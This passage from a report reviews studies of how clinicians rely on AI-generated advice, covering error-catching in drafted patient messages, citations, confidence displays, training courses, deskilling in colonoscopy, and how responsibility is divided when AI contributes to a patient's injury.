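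### Faulty drafts of messages to patients

The physicians in Pakistan had to work out a diagnosis. Reviewing a draft reply is less demanding, and a doctor may only ask whether the text looks ready to send. Biro and colleagues simulated this task in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors.

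Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the error in each faulty draft. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician corrected all four. A catch rate of about one-third is close to the lower value used earlier to calculate how many errors remain after sign-off.

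The physicians seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate, although more than one in five drafts were faulty. A hospital that asks its doctors whether a drafting tool is safe could therefore get a favorable answer even when they have overlooked its errors.

The simulation had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so some of the errors might have occurred without AI. The patients were also invented. In practice, physicians might remember a patient well enough to spot a mistake, or they might have 40 other messages waiting and read less carefully.

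*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots at working clinics, adoption was low and clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they used. These edits offer some reassurance, but they are weak evidence that clinicians checked the drafts for errors, because a doctor can shorten the greeting and make the tone warmer while leaving the wrong dose in place.

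### Separating good reliance from bad

A hospital needs to know both how often the AI leads clinicians to correct their mistakes and how often it leads them to abandon correct answers. An average accuracy score combines the two, but they can be measured separately if clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often clinicians adopted the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. A clinician who always copied the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse.

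In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to CORA, a dermatology assistant. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. If it rates the passages as insufficient, it revises the search and tries again, up to three rounds in total. A language model then writes an answer from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

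In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published results show how the first answers were divided:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
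|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it could correct their mistake (RAIR = 64.3%). They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA could mislead them (RSR = 64.6%). They were therefore neither copying CORA nor ignoring it, but they made the wrong choice in about a third of each kind of case.

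Physicians gained 110 correct answers with CORA's help and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 87. CORA led them to make 17 of those 23 changes. The totals imply that in the other six cases CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer and the physician changed it anyway, perhaps because the sources had raised a doubt.

The physicians were right in 608 cases. They would have been right in 644 (87.5%) if they had copied CORA every time, and in 692 (94.0%) if they had always kept the better of the two answers. So in this test they lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from CORA, although their judgment contained enough information to do much better than CORA alone.

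RAIR and RSR can also show when an assistant stops being useful. At the rates in this study, the AI corrects about 64 of every 100 mistakes it could correct and causes about 35 of every 100 it could cause. It would do more harm than good only if chances to mislead were more than about 1.8 times as common as chances to correct. That could happen if a very good specialist used a mediocre system. The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same, but physicians would probably become more skeptical of a system that was often wrong.

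These measures compare a doctor's first answer with the final one, so a hospital cannot calculate them when the doctor starts from an AI-written draft. It can still measure how many errors the doctor catches, but not how many the doctor would have avoided without the draft.

### When a citation looks supportive

Developers often add citations so that clinicians can check an answer for themselves. In the dermatology study, the physicians' opinion of the citations was closely related to whether they followed CORA:

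| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians made better decisions if CORA was right and much worse ones if it was wrong. In 15 of 23 cases, physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one after judging that a source supported the wrong answer.

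The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. In cases where only one of the two answers was right, CORA's was the right one in 121 of 144 (84%) when at least one source seemed supportive, and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. Following a seemingly supportive citation was therefore usually the better choice, but the physicians had almost no protection left in the minority of cases where CORA was wrong.

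Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can be on the right topic without proving the answer. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to prescribe for acne in a pregnant woman. The software answers "doxycycline" and accurately quotes a guideline that recommends it for acne, but the quoted passage does not mention pregnancy, during which doctors normally avoid the drug. A reader who checks only that the source exists and covers the subject will accept the answer.

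The evidence that citations cause this harm is limited. The key comparison involves only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. They relied on ratings the physicians gave after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have rated the source generously, in which case the rating would partly reflect the decision to follow CORA. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, and some of the overall gain may have come from a second look at the question.

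Other research makes a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased nonexperts' trust in AI answers. They also cite a study in which heat maps highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced the AI led radiologists to accept its diagnoses more quickly, whether the diagnoses were correct or incorrect. A decisive experiment would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only match the topic.

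Better citations may still help. *Verifiable by Construction* tests answers that come with word-for-word quotations from their sources. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in the source, which would expose an invented one. Judging whether the quotation proves the claim is harder. The researchers use another language model for this, after comparing such judgments with people's. The acne answer would pass the first check but should fail the second if the judging model detects that the passage leaves out pregnancy.

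### Warning lights and explanations

Another approach is to tell clinicians how likely the answer is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others were also told ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and saw, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. Each rating was the average of three ratings from language models of different families.

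The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial of 44 physicians, although the two trials used different models and cannot be compared directly. This trial is the best evidence here that a display can help when the AI is wrong, because half of the recommendations were deliberately faulty and the researchers measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning.

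The trial tested the general accuracy figure together with the lights rating each case, so the gain could have come from either. The lights seem more likely to have helped, because the general figure was the same for every case and physicians could not use it to spot faulty advice. The overall score also cannot show whether red or yellow lights led physicians to reject some sound advice.

The planted errors may have made the lights look more useful than they would be in a clinic. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's answers, while the three rating models produced their own judgments and could detect the conflict. When a language model makes a natural mistake, other models trained on similar text may make it too. The light would then be green, and a doctor who had come to rely on it might check less carefully than with no light.

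Explanations might help by showing the clinician how the AI reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, and the researchers did not correct any errors in the AI's output.

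| Output shown to the radiologist | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for its first choice, 80% for all five |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

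Step-by-step reasoning was the only format with a clear benefit. Radiologists who saw it scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. The list was slightly longer than the reasoning on average, so length does not explain the difference.

Better diagnoses explain some of the advantage that step-by-step explanations had over a bare diagnosis. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly instead of 15. A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained five percentage points from the extra correct answer, without learning anything from the explanation. The remaining advantage could be as small as about two points. Spitzer and colleagues also found a smaller gain, 4.6 points over no AI, when they accounted for the time radiologists took and the length of the text. To isolate the effect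 of the explanation, researchers would have to show the same diagnosis with and without the explanation.

A study of skin lesions came closer to that comparison, with less encouraging results. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that primary care physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% when they saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation and by 25.8% when they saw the prediction alone. The difference could be due to chance, so the explanations may have done no harm, but they did not make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. They did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right, which could be useful if an unsure doctor orders a biopsy or asks a colleague.

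People without medical training responded differently. When the AI was right, an explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the bare prediction. Readers of written explanations therefore seem to need enough expertise to recognize a bad one. A dermatologist may be able to do this for a mole but may be closer to a lay reader when the software explains a heart rhythm.

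### Trust is a different result from accuracy

Some studies measure whether a display makes clinicians trust the AI more. In 2026, Adams, Marx and colleagues tested claim-by-claim fact-checking with 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 trust ratings. The software split a treatment recommendation into claims and linked each claim to the guideline that supported it. Clinicians trusted these recommendations much more than those with traditional explanations.

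Like the links between a draft note and its transcript, these links should help reviewers find invented claims but not omissions. A useful display would raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in faulty ones, so a trial needs to include both and measure what clinicians decide. If a fact-checking program marked a false claim as supported, the mark could persuade a doctor just as a misleading citation might.

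Information about a model can raise clinicians' trust in it even when they have not understood that information. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, with results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from a machine-learning model. After viewing information about how researchers had validated the model, the physicians rated it as more reliable, but most could not then describe the validation. The FDA recommends similar disclosures for decision-support software, but Hussain's finding suggests that they can reassure doctors without helping them judge the software.

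A hospital choosing between displays should therefore ask for results from cases where the AI was wrong. The warning lights have some evidence of this kind from a randomized trial, though only with planted errors. Step-by-step reasoning improved overall accuracy in one experiment, and fact-checking has been shown to increase trust. Citations help doctors accept good advice but need a safeguard against sources that only look relevant.

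### A live trial that found no copying

Most of these experiments used invented or stored cases, and many had unusually high error rates. Doctors who treat real patients might be harder to mislead. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China.

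Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot called PreA for about three and a half minutes before their appointment. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read before seeing the patient. For the other third, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex beforehand.

If specialists had been copying PreA, their notes should have looked different when they had a report. The researchers trained a program to tell the two kinds of notes apart, using 576 notes from visits with a report and 300 from visits without one, but it did no better than chance. Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences.

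The trial is useful evidence against wholesale copying, but its design made copying difficult. The researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste the text into the record. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on it. A hospital that puts the same report inside its record system, with a button to insert it into the note, should not expect the same result.

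The test could also have missed a small number of harmful errors. PreA's diagnoses conflicted with the specialists' in only a few percent of the notes, and many notes had no diagnosis to compare. If wrong suggestions had misled specialists in one visit out of 50, a program looking for general differences between hundreds of notes would probably not have detected it. The researchers planted no errors because it would have been unethical to mislead doctors who were treating patients. They also did not measure how often specialists rejected the mistakes PreA made on its own.

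The reports affected the visits in other ways. Average consultation time fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. They may have used those suggestions well, reaching the same diagnoses in less time. But the suggestions could still have influenced the specialists' thinking even though their notes did not change.

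A hospital could measure that influence without planting errors. For a small share of cases, clinicians could record their own answer before the software shows its advice, and independent experts could later decide who was right. This would require many decisions, because the cases that count are rare. In the dermatology study, the physician was right and the AI wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions (6.5%). At that rate, a hospital would need about 1,500 decisions to collect 100 such cases, and its estimate of RSR would still be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

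## Training clinicians to judge AI output

A source or a warning light beside an AI answer helps only clinicians who know enough to question the answer. Some universities and professional bodies now teach clinicians to do this, in courses that range from a 90-minute recording to a 20-hour program. It is unclear whether the courses work, because the best-known trials trained every participant and so had no untrained group for comparison.

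### What a clinician has to be able to do

Clinicians should know whether a tool suits the patient before they read its output. This depends on which patients the developer tested the tool on and what information it receives. A chatbot that receives only the symptoms a doctor types in can't account for last week's blood test.

Clinicians should also form their own view of a case before seeing the AI's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for hospital trainees and describes DEFT-AI, a supervision method in which trainees must explain their diagnostic reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation.

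Clinicians do not have time to verify every sentence of AI output, so they have to choose which claims to check. The priority is any claim that would change the treatment if it were wrong, such as the diagnosis, a drug, a dose or an allergy.

Clinicians also have to look for what the AI left out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large enough to justify teaching readers to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software.

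Clinicians also need to report failures. When a doctor corrects a wrong dose, reporting the original input, the output and the software version may help the hospital find the same fault in other patients' records.

Judging AI output requires medical knowledge. A German trainee interviewed by Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." Clinical training also makes fluent AI explanations less persuasive, though it doesn't remove their influence completely, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. A course on AI may therefore need to teach doctors how to weigh advice from any source.

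### A wrong suggestion, checked step by step

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has had burning urination for two days, and since last night a fever and pain in her side. An AI assistant suggests that she has a simple bladder infection. It recommends five days of nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, and adds that the drug is a standard first choice, older patients tolerate it well and she needs no change of dose. The advice is well written and would suit many patients, but it is wrong for her. A careful doctor could find this out as follows:

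1. **Fit.** The doctor knows that this assistant receives only the patient's age and main complaint. It has no information about the fever, the pain in her side or her blood tests.
2. **Own view.** Before opening the suggestion, the doctor notes that fever and pain in the side may mean the infection has reached a kidney.
3. **Claims that would change treatment.** The whole plan depends on the diagnosis of a simple bladder infection, which conflicts with the doctor's note. Nitrofurantoin works in the bladder but doesn't reach high enough levels in kidney tissue. The doctor then checks the claim about dose against the record, which shows that her kidneys are working at about a quarter of the normal rate. Doctors normally avoid the drug altogether at that level.
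4. **Omissions.** The doctor lists what a plan for a kidney infection should contain and looks for each item. The suggestion has no physical examination, no urine culture and no advice about when to go to the hospital.
5. **Report.** After arranging the right care, the doctor reports that the assistant recommended a drug and dose without any information about kidney function.

A less careful reviewer might have looked up nitrofurantoin, found that guidelines recommend it for bladder infections and approved the plan.

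### What existing courses cover

Two trials in Pakistan admitted only physicians who had completed an AI course. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration for the first trial, specified at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, later said the training lasted 20 hours, which is consistent with that minimum, and included how to recognize when the AI is wrong. In the second trial, planted errors misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists that trial's entry rules, which required hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

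*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much shorter course, a 90-minute recorded workshop on using AI for diagnosis, treatment and triage. It reached 326 physicians in 39 countries, 308 of whom had no previous training in AI. The workshop emphasized ethical and responsible use, with brief segments on privacy, account settings and the use of AI in clinical reasoning. It told physicians to examine the AI's reasoning before accepting an answer. The test afterwards used multiple-choice questions about clinical cases and had a pass mark of 80%.

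The University of Nebraska Medical Center teaches clinicians to evaluate AI without teaching them to code. Early sessions cover the basics of AI, data interpretation and prompt writing. The course also examines why failures often come from people and organizations rather than from the model alone, which should help clinicians recognize problems such as an accurate sepsis alert going to the wrong nurse.

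The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for doctors who use AI to examine the bowel. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the curriculum covers algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use software that could help. This is useful because a doctor who ignores every prompt avoids automation bias but gets no benefit from the tool.

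Training requirements are looser than these courses might suggest. The EU's AI literacy duty, as adopted in 2024, prescribed no course or exam, and the United Kingdom's national commission has recommended staff training that the government has not yet put in place. Trainees are already using AI. Dreher and colleagues interviewed 17 German trainees in general practice, of whom 15 used it at least several times a week, mostly through free applications on their own devices. They had received no structured teaching on it. Most had seen it produce false information, and three said that its answers had come close to influencing them strongly. Seven thought general practitioners were especially at risk because they often work alone, and one explained that a hospital trainee can call a senior physician.

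These trainees may be more interested in AI than most, since the researchers interviewed only 17 of the 48 people they contacted. But their habits show that a course limited to a hospital's approved software would miss much of what young doctors use.

### What the trials of training measured

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first Pakistani trial. The researchers trained 60 physicians, then randomly gave half of them access to ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources, and the other half only the usual sources. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases, and expert graders scored their reasoning.

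| | Usual sources only | Usual sources and ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested |

After adjustment, access to ChatGPT raised scores by 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), with no significant difference in time per case. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT helped these physicians on written cases, but it doesn't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. If untrained physicians with ChatGPT would have scored 60%, the course added about 11 points, whereas it added nothing if they would have scored the same 71% as the trained group.

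Goh and colleagues found a gain of only two points among US physicians whom they had not trained. The Pakistani course may not explain the difference, because the US physicians scored 74% without AI, which left them far less room to improve. The two trials also used different models and took place in different health systems.

The Pakistani results suggest what a course could teach. ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they still failed to use some of its good advice. Yet LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. A teacher could build exercises around such cases.

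A better test of training would randomly assign physicians to the AI course or to an equally long course on another medical subject, then give them all ChatGPT. By the estimate in Akhtar's registration, 25 physicians per group would be enough to detect a difference of eight points, so such a trial need not be large. Two more groups, taking the same two courses but tested without ChatGPT, would show whether the AI course had simply improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Researchers should also repeat the test several months later, since people forget what they learn.

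The test cases need to include both good and bad advice, because a course could make doctors too suspicious of the AI. In the dermatology study of the AI assistant CORA, the AI had 171 chances to correct a physician's mistake and 48 chances to mislead a physician who was right. Suppose a course raised the share of correct answers that physicians kept despite bad advice (relative self-reliance) from 65% to 85%, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted (relative AI reliance) from 64% to 54%. Physicians would keep about 10 more correct answers but miss about 17 more corrections, so they would make more mistakes overall.

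Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one randomized trial on whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. It was the planted-error trial, which had no untrained group. The study by Qunaibi and colleagues can't settle the question either. Average scores rose from 56.9% to 77.6% after their workshop, but physicians took the first test without AI and the second with GPT-4, so the gain combines the effects of the course and the software. Only 326 of the 1,665 eligible physicians completed the study, and the lead researcher had prepared and presented the course. Letting half of the physicians use GPT-4 in the first test would have shown how much the software raised scores without training.

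### Students and their sense of being influenced

Medical students start using AI before they have much knowledge to check it against. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a diagnostic exercise. The students ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

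Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. Their ratings showed that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether the change was good.

The exercise had no group that reconsidered the case without AI, so some students might have changed their rankings anyway. Students with the lowest initial scores gained the most, which is partly expected because they had the most room to improve. Neither problem affects the lesson that asking students whether they used AI critically will not show who was misled. Teachers need to record students' answers before and after they use AI, score both, and go through the harmful changes with them.

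Confidence is a poor guide to how well clinicians judge AI output, too. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* found that physicians who had previously been exposed to AI were more confident in their decisions about written cases. Physicians in the 90-minute course also became more confident about using AI, but a hospital should not take that as evidence that they had learned to judge it.

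AI can help students in some settings and harm them in others. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which AI improved students' reasoning. The trial used only three cases with characteristic findings and gave students a standard prompt, so the AI was probably more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the accuracy of 111 novices, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

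### Never acquiring the skill

Liu and colleagues distinguish deskilling, in which an experienced doctor loses an ability, from "never-skilling", in which a trainee never develops it. They give the example of a student who asks a language model for the possible causes of sudden breathlessness. If the student never practices separating heart problems from lung problems, they may not build the mental picture of each disease that doctors use to recognize it. Such a student would also have little knowledge to check the AI's answers against.

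This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues offer it as part of a theoretical framework, and no long-term trial has followed students who learn with and without AI. Some early results favor AI tutoring. In a 2025 randomized trial that Liu and colleagues cite, students on an AI-driven learning platform averaged 84.47 on academic performance, and the other students averaged 81.72. The platform's users also increased their daily study time by 41.5%, which may explain the small gain. Exam scores can't show whether these students would diagnose patients better on their own.

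The quality of AI teaching material is another concern. Sánchez describes a study in which experts assessed GPT-4's summaries of the typical features of 184 diseases. They judged 56.0% good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. A student learning a disease from a deficient summary could not correct it as easily as a specialist could.

Liu and colleagues want medical schools to concentrate on how diseases work, so that students can tell whether an AI's suggestion makes physiological sense. In one proposed exercise, students receive a case with an AI-written list of possible diagnoses. They have to find the diagnoses that sound plausible but conflict with the patient's physiology, and explain why. For assessment, Liu and colleagues suggest oral presentations in which students reason aloud, since software can easily write a take-home case report. Supervisors would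 also assess how residents use AI. These proposals are consistent with the evidence on automation bias, but schools still need to test them.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Although 88% of physicians told the American Medical Association that they were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills, their answers don't show whether skills were actually lost. More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

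Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They counted only colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a decline of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

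The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the result. But the study had no centers that continued without AI over the same months, and Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

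The Hospitalist reports that rates fell more at centers where they had started higher. The Polish researchers took this to suggest that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. Chance could produce the same pattern, since a center that does unusually well for three months tends to do worse in the next three. Chance would explain the difference between centers, but not the decline across all of them.

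The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues reached a different result. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
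| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of vigilance might be temporary. They also cite a study in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, a habit that could carry over to the next patient examined without AI.

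The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, where a loss of skill might appear first. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

The trial is weak evidence about never-skilling as well. The inexperienced doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and third phases, and they might have improved over that time without AI. A comparison group of trainees who never had AI would have shown whether using it slowed learning.

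If the Polish decline is real, a study that compares AI-assisted colonoscopies with unassisted ones by the same doctors would overstate the benefit of AI by six percentage points, because its baseline would be the reduced rate of 22.4% instead of 28.4%. One reaction collected by the Science Media Centre was that the loss may not matter if AI finds more disease overall. This is reasonable for a bowel unit whose software is always available, but its doctors would still need to find the growths the software misses.

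### Practice without AI and planted errors

The Polish study suggests that continuing to work without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve a doctor's skill. Its doctors performed an average of 34 unassisted colonoscopies each in the three months after AI was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. Doctors may need longer blocks of unassisted work, or feedback on what they missed, but no trial has compared these arrangements.

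Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, but acknowledges that they are untested. A simple audit would have trouble detecting a decline in one doctor. With 34 colonoscopies and a true detection rate of 28%, the measured rate could easily fall between 13% and 44%. To reliably detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before AI is introduced and 820 after. At the Polish doctors' pace, one doctor would take six years to perform 820, while all 19 together would take about four months. Hospitals should therefore use these audits to monitor whole departments and use other methods for individual doctors, such as having a colleague review recordings of their procedures.

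A test set gives quicker results for image readers. Every year, the hospital could ask each radiologist to read the same 100 stored scans without AI, including some showing cancers that its software had missed. It could then compare each reader's results with the previous year's. Readers might try harder on a test than in their daily work, so a good score would show that they still had the skill but not that they were routinely using it.

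Errors planted in AI output could give clinicians practice at rejecting bad advice. So far, researchers have mainly used them to measure how often people go wrong, and no trial has yet shown that practice with them improves later decisions. Doctors may not learn from results alone. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians had difficulty learning from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Its experiments were simplified, with only two possible actions, but they are a reason to explain each planted error soon after the exercise instead of expecting doctors to work it out themselves.

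Planted errors are safest in training exercises, because a false allergy in a live record could harm a patient before anyone removed it. A teacher could take 20 old draft notes, insert a wrong dose in one, remove an important symptom from another, and mix the altered notes with sound drafts. Scoring the doctor's edits to the sound drafts too would show whether the doctor had become better at finding errors or had just started making more changes to every draft.

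## How responsibility is divided among developers, hospitals and clinicians

When AI contributes to a patient's injury, one party may have been able to prevent the error, another may have to answer for it professionally, and a third may have to pay. For example, the developer may be the only one able to find a fault in its software, while the doctor who relied on it answers to a licensing board and the hospital's insurer compensates the patient. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, notes that people often confuse legal liability with clinicians' duties, and both with the obligations of hospitals and vendors.

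### Who can prevent an error

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* assigns tasks according to what each party controls. A doctor usually can't inspect the training data, change an update or tell from a few patients that the software has become less accurate, so those tasks belong to someone else. The table follows the paper's division and adds what each party should do after an error. The European Union's AI Act will make some of the hospital's tasks legal duties.

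| | Before use | During use | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Define the intended use, document the limits, validate the system | Validate and announce every update | Find the fault, correct it and warn other hospitals |
| Hospital | Choose the system, test it locally, train staff | Monitor results, give staff time to check, keep a way of working without the system | Suspend the system if necessary and look for other affected patients |
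| Clinician | Learn which patients the system suits | Interpret the output in light of the patient's condition | Correct the patient's care, tell the patient and report the output |

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness in one arm. Her doctors suspect a stroke and want to give her a drug that dissolves clots. They first need a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the brain, which the drug would make worse. The scan shows a small bleed, but the radiologist reports none. The woman receives the drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

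In one version of the case, the cause is a model update, released by the developer three weeks earlier, that misses small bleeds on images from the hospital's type of scanner. The software marked the patient's scan as normal, and the radiologist agreed after a quick look. The developer should have tested the update on images from that scanner. The hospital could have found the fault by running the updated software on a fixed set of its own past scans, provided the developer had announced the change. The radiologist was the last person who could have prevented the injury, but she was less able than the developer or the hospital to know that the software had become worse. She is still responsible for her own reading, because her job was to examine the scan.

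In the other version, the software works properly and flags the bleed, but the radiologist looks once and dismisses the warning. If the developer and the hospital did everything in the table, as they may have, she was the person best able to prevent the error and is accountable for it. An investigator should still check how many of the warnings she saw that week were false. If nine in ten were, the hospital may have set the alert threshold too low and given its radiologists a reason to ignore the warnings.

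### Who pays under US law

A US patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. After the faulty update, the case against the radiologist would depend on whether a competent colleague would have seen the bleed without help. If she had dismissed a correct warning, the patient's lawyer could also use the warning as evidence against her.

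A hospital can be liable for its clinicians' negligence or for its own. It generally has to pay for the negligence of its employees, including most nurses. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still have to pay if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that. A hospital also has a duty to check doctors' competence before it lets them practice, and to supervise them. A patient could argue that the hospital should take the same care in choosing software and testing updates, but courts have had few chances to consider that argument.

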